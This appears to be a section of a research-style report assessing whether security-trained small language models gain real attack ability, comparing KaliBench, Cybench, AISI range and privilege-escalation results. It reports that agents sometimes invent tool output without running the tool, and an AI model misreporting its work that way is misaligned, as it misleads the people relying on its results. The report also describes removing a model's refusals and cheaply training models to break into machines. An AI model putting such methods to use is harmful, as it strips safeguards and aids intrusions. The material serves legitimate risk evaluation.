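A model that completes each step 90% of the time has about a 3% chance of completing all 32. If learning a little more raises its success rate per step to 92%, that chance rises to 7%. But if the model at 90% gets an independent second try at every failed step, it completes each step 99% of the time and all 32 steps 72% of the time. Real second tries are rarely independent, because small models often repeat the command that just failed.

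A capture-the-flag test usually counts the share of challenges in which the model finds the hidden text, so a model that completes nine of the ten steps in a challenge gets no credit for that challenge. Some tests therefore split each challenge into subtasks. Scores also depend on the number of attempts, since some teams count a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds and others allow only one.

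A solve rate doesn't show how a model reached its answer. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes agents that invent a tool's output without running the tool, which a pass-or-fail score can't detect. It also reports that removing 71 apparent cases of memorised challenges lowered average success by 29 percentage points.

Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, test whether a model can carry out longer attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds networks of several machines with a chain of weaknesses and counts how many steps of the chain a model completes. According to AISI, its ranges lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-defended company.

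### KaliBench: writing one command

KaliBench tests whether a model can turn a request in plain English into a command for one of the programs in Kali Linux, which is one part of carrying out an attack. It has 5,000 test questions on 1,642 programs, some for attack and some for defence. The table shows the percentage of commands that each model got exactly right in three conditions: from memory, with a list of 20 programs that included the right one, and with both the list and the manuals for those programs. Brackets show the difference in percentage points from the general model at the top of each group.

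| Model | From memory | With a list | With manuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.5 | 18.2 | 62.7 |
| Llama-Primus-Base | 15.8 (+3.3) | 19.3 (+1.1) | 60.3 (−2.4) |
| Llama-Primus-Merged | 16.3 (+3.8) | 21.0 (+2.8) | 65.2 (+2.5) |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | 14.7 (+2.2) | 19.1 (+0.9) | 56.2 (−6.5) |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | 13.3 (+0.8) | 18.6 (+0.4) | 66.6 (+3.9) |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3 | 24.1 | 73.1 |
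| RedSage-8B-Ins | 19.7 (+1.4) | 26.1 (+2.0) | 67.2 (−5.9) |
| RedSage-8B-DPO | 18.2 (−0.1) | 25.4 (+1.3) | 68.1 (−5.0) |

Llama-Primus-Base gives the cleanest comparison, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is its actual base. Its gain from memory is more than four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The Cisco and RedSage models had different instruction tuning from the general models above them, which could explain some of the differences between them.

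Llama-Primus-Base seems to have learned mostly which program does which job. It chose the right program from memory 67.3% of the time, compared with 61.7% for its base model. Once both models had a list to choose from, its lead in exact commands shrank to 1.1 points, which could be chance.

The manuals raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 50.2 points, about fifteen times as much as training on Trend Micro's security text did. The manuals are free, and anyone can paste one into a prompt. Two reviews of penetration-testing agents reach similar conclusions. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) argues that models lack the specialised knowledge to set a tool's options precisely and must get it from an outside source. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) recommends supplying documentation instead of relying on a model's memory.

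Four of the six adapted models used the manuals less well than the general models did. Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct chose the right program 92.5% of the time with only the list, but 86.8% with the manuals added. It may have become worse at following long instructions, which would matter in an attack that produces pages of output.

KaliBench is a limited test of whether a model can carry out attacks. It scores a single command without running it, and marks a command wrong if it does the job with a different program. Members of the RedSage team created the test, and its questions draw on Kali documentation, which was part of RedSage's training text. That should have favoured RedSage, but its gains were small.

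### Where Llama 3.1 8B goes wrong

Probst, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, tested Llama 3.1 8B itself on real attacks. Each model started with an ordinary account on a practice Linux machine and had to gain full administrator control, known as privilege escalation. Each of the 12 machines had one planted weakness. A model had three runs of up to 40 rounds on each machine, and one successful run counted as solving it. Because Llama refused some requests, the team used a version with its refusals removed.

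The table shows how many of the 12 machines each model took over. The hints were short and general, such as which part of the system to look at. The "techniques" were five changes to the harness, including asking the model to analyse each result before acting and looking up passages from two public hacking guides.

| Model | No help | Hints | Techniques | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
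| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| WhiteRabbitNeo 7B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 10 |

Probst and colleagues read the records of failed runs and found six recurring problems. Only one was missing knowledge of how to exploit a weakness. In the other five, the models:

- wrote long commands that didn't work
- called functions that didn't exist
- tried things in no particular order
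- repeated themselves
- ignored useful output

On one machine, every model reasoned correctly about the relevant type of weakness but missed an example of it in the output it had just received.

Their results also let us compare adding knowledge with adding a reflection step. They ran Llama with hints and 24 combinations of techniques. Over eight pairs of otherwise identical set-ups, Llama solved an average of 2.1 more machines with the analysis step than without it. With the hacking guides, it solved 0.25 more, also over eight pairs. Probst and colleagues rate the guides more highly because they were part of the best combination. With 12 machines and three runs, a difference of one machine could easily be chance, but the gap between the two averages is less likely to be.

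WhiteRabbitNeo 7B is the closest to a security-adapted model in this test. It did slightly better than the two general models when given only hints, but worse with everything switched on. It also timed out often, and its base, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, was not tested, so the result doesn't show what its security training added.

This study applies to Foundation-Sec-8B and Llama-Primus more directly than any other, because it tests the model family they come from. It suggests that these models are limited mostly by something security text doesn't teach. *PentestChain* (Patel and Almaiah, 2026) cites earlier research for a recurring "knowledge-execution gap", in which small models often describe an attack correctly and then fail to carry it out. Its own system works around the problem by using a fixed table of 41 entries to choose most of the exploits, so that a 7B model only has to label and rank.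 *From Assistant to Agent* (2026) examined failures in two other attack systems and found that many occurred when the model had to turn its intention into an exact command, even when the tools were interactive.

### Larger models: knowledge and solve rates diverge

Amazon compared its model Nova Premier with the earlier Nova Pro on publicly available cybersecurity questions and 40 public capture-the-flag challenges. Nova Premier did clearly better on the questions but not consistently better on the challenges (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*). In several challenges, it outlined the right approach but stopped before producing a working attack.

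The result is weaker evidence than it looks. Content filters blocked at least one exploit before the model could finish it, and Krishna and colleagues suspect that safety training held the model back in others. The test also had only forty challenges. If the models solved about 20% of them, their scores would have to differ by about 17 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, so the test could have missed a substantial improvement.

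Meta's report on Code World Model gives WMDP-Cyber scores alongside results from three tests that required the models to act. Each model had ten attempts at every challenge, with up to 15 minutes per attempt.

| Model | WMDP-Cyber (%) | Cybench challenges solved (of 40) | Hack The Box steps completed (%) | Program exploits (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5 | 7 | 54.2 | 1 |
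| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 69.0 | 10 | 53.7 | 2 |
| Code World Model (32B) | 63.6 | 10 | 41.0 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4 | 11 | 41.9 | 2 |

On Cybench, a set of professional capture-the-flag challenges, the model with the highest score on the WMDP-Cyber knowledge test solved the fewest challenges (7), and the model with the lowest score solved the most (11). That difference is only about one standard error, so it may be due to chance, but the nine-point lead on WMDP-Cyber brought no visible advantage.

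On the Hack The Box machines, which imitate real servers, the two models with more knowledge completed more steps. This may be because Meta told the models which weaknesses were present and what the intermediate steps were. When a model failed a step, it was given the correct result and went on to the next one. This removed much of the need to plan and to recover from mistakes, which made the test closer to a series of separate questions. Even with this help, no model took over any of the ten machines.

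Neither study shows what happens when one model learns more about security, because both compare models that differ in size, general training and willingness to attack. All four of Meta's are also much larger than 8 billion parameters. For Foundation-Sec-8B, the studies give only a reason not to treat a knowledge score as a measure of attack ability.

### Practice adds more than reading

Someone who wanted a dangerous open-weight model could go beyond security text and train it directly on attacks, using a program to check whether each attack worked. Meta cites OpenAI's 2025 work on gpt-oss as an example of developers exploring such retraining. Three projects from 2026 give figures for much smaller models.

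In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3 4B on privilege escalation. They generated practice machines with randomly chosen names, passwords and weaknesses, and excluded every specific detail of the 12 test machines. The model first learned from 2,000 recordings of a larger model succeeding. It then practised by itself, with a reward for gaining administrator control. Across 120 test runs, its success rate within 20 rounds rose from 40.8% to 79.2% after the recordings and to 93.3% after the practice. The training cost about $121.

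The recordings that worked best came from a teacher that had to break in without seeing the solution. A model trained on them succeeded 73.2% of the time on held-back practice machines, compared with 65.2% for a model trained on recordings from a teacher that had seen the solution. Normann and colleagues suggest that recordings made without the solution show how to explore and recover from dead ends. Articles about vulnerabilities usually leave out these steps.

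In *CT0*, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches (2026) of the security company Alias Robotics had a larger model guide Qwen3.5-4B through tasks from the company's records of security agents at work. With one attempt of at most five steps per subtask, the trained model solved 36 of 171 Cybench subtasks, while its base model solved 13. The same training lowered its score for extracting facts about vulnerabilities from text from 47.0% to 38.0%, so attack performance can rise while a skill closer to defensive analysis falls. The Cybench result comes from the model's seller, and the test is a poor guide to overall ability, since Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored only 29.2% on it, below the company's 30B model.

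KaliBench offers the closest comparison between training on security text and training on writing commands. Li, Suryanto and colleagues trained RedSage-8B-Ins further on 3,504 requests paired with correct commands, then rewarded it for generating correct commands.

| Starting model | What the training added | Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.76 billion tokens of security text | KaliBench, from memory | 12.5 | 15.8 |
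| RedSage-8B-Ins | 3,504 commands, then rewards | KaliBench, from memory | 19.7 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2,000 recorded attacks, then rewards | Privilege escalation | 40.8 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Guided practice on security tasks | Cybench subtasks | 7.6 | 21.1 |

RedSage's 12.5-point gain is almost four times that of Llama-Primus-Base, and it came from training on a tiny fraction as much text. Part of the gain probably comes from learning how this test phrases its commands, because the practice examples came from the same collection as the test.

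The form of the training material may matter as much as its content. RedSage was trained on 11 million tokens of capture-the-flag write-ups as ordinary text and hardly improved on offensive skills. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) lists a project that used a language model to turn such write-ups into simulated sessions and reported a gain of 13.1 points on capture-the-flag tests. It also lists a project that used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B, the base model Cisco and Trend Micro used, on cryptography challenges, so this kind of training is open to anyone with that model.

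### Two ways knowledge could still matter

Security knowledge could give a model a better starting point for practice. Normann and colleagues left out of training one family of weaknesses involving Docker, software that runs programs in isolated containers. Their trained model succeeded in only 2 of 10 runs on it. In the failed runs it identified the weakness and usually gained control inside a container, but couldn't use that to take control of the machine. They think the original model may have had too little knowledge of Docker, because reinforcement learning tends to strengthen what a model can already do. Google's Gemma 4 31B solved the same task in all 10 runs without any of this training.

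That is suggestive, but Gemma is almost eight times as large and may be better at long tasks for that reason. A direct test would give Llama 3.1 8B and Foundation-Sec-8B the same practice and then compare them. Based on the cost for the 4B model, this would cost perhaps a few hundred dollars, but nobody appears to have published such a test. It therefore remains possible that learning from security text helps a model carry out attacks only after further training.

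A model's security knowledge could also help a person carry out an attack. The person can type the commands, notice errors and change the plan, which small models do badly. Patel and Almaiah describe an early system, PentestGPT, in which the model supplied the ideas and a person copied each command across. They also note that on another benchmark, AutoPenBench, agents with human help did far better than agents alone. Neither example shows that a person using Foundation-Sec-8B would do better than a person using Llama 3.1 8B.

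KaliBench gives a rough idea of how large that benefit might be. An adapted model would name the right program more often, by about five points, which could save a beginner some time. A skilled tester would probably know the program already, and either user could get a much bigger improvement by giving the manual to a general model. Measuring the benefit properly would take a trial that randomly assigned people to one model or the other, and no such trial seems to exist.

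### How far ahead the newest models are

The leading closed models are well beyond the level at which these differences matter. One of AISI's ranges is a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise. AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16.

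OpenAI's models have also improved quickly. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber skills, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top "Elite" category.

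Irregular also tested both models on CyScenarioBench, where a model has to carry out a complete attack, adapting its plan and recovering from failures. The average success rate was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest KaliBench score of any system tested, 61.7%, so even the model that scored best at writing correct commands can still fail to complete an attack.

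Open-weight models are behind these systems but far ahead of the adapted 8B models. AISI found that their lag on cyber tasks had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025, but cautioned that this doesn't predict whether they will match the latest jumps. On KaliBench, the open-weight GLM-5.2 got 41.3% of commands right from memory, compared with 16.3% for the best of Cisco's and Trend Micro's 8B models. On the 12 privilege-escalation machines, DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in 99.2% of runs with no special training, but its weights, at about 160 GB, are too large for a home graphics card. Gemma 4 31B, which fits on one, succeeded in 80.8% of runs.
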